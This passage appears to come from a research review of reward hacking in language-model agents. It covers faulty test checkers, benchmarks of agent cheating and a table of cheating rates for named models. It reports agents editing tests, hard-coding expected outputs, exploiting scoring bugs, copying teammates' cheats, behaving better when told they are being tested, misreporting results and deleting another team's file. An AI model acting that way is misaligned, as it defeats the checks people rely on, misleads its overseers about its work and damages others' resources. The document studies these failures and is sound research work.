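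Verma reports that the hacking stopped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset. If the two accuracy figures came from evaluations of that size on six datasets, a drop of at least 6.9 points would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. Two later evaluations of the best gated version, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved the discrepancy.

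Removing the behavior points and rewarding only F1 also failed. The agent searched excessively, and the run collapsed by about step 600. Verma's explanation is that several different rewards rarely stop providing a learning signal at the same time.

### What a correct checker leaves out

A checker that is always right eliminates reward-model error for the property it checks, but real checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Some, like the one used by Hong and colleagues, reject many correct solutions, which teaches a policy to avoid valid ways of writing an answer. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous because the policy can exploit those mistakes.

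Faulty tests do the most harm on hard problems, where the policy has the most to learn. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program, and 1% of the programs the starting policy writes are wrong but still pass. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so the share of passing programs that are correct doesn't change. That share is about 97% on a problem that the starting policy solves 30% of the time, but only 9% on one that it solves 0.1% of the time.

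In this idealized case, accuracy can level off but never fall, because the tests never score a wrong program above a correct one. In real training, what the policy learns on one problem also affects how it handles others. A trick that works everywhere, such as editing the test file, could spread from hard problems to easy ones that the policy used to solve properly.

Models do find such tricks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses programming tasks in which an agent can write the expected test results into its code or edit the tests. A language-model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, while held-out tests added little. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) covers longer tasks with other shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby metadata. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models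 that exploited bugs in scoring code, even though they disavowed such strategies when asked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and that all five cheated.

When agents share their work, catching one agent's cheat may not stop others from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. These agents were not being trained, but a training run that reused earlier solutions could spread cheats in the same way.

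Even perfect tests would leave some qualities unmeasured. A program can pass them all and still be hard to read or maintain. Verma describes two search agents with the same accuracy, one that reads what it finds and one that answers from memory. Only the first is likely to answer questions about facts it has not memorized. Such qualities decline most when they compete with what the check rewards, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

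### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026, news reports said that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) gives further results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

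| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven lowest places. The benchmark also counts behavior other than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is large, but the differences among the leaders are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

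Low cheating rates may partly reflect models recognizing that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative. On the author's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had tied in Gray Swan's tests, so the rates depend on the scenarios. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also easy to miss. The author at first took several flagged runs for grader errors, then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

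Gray Swan's results describe finished models, so they don't show whether the models' training rewards saturated. Developers could have lowered the rates by repairing faulty tests or by training models not to exploit them. A model trained not to exploit faulty tests might still cheat when a new kind of check can also be exploited.
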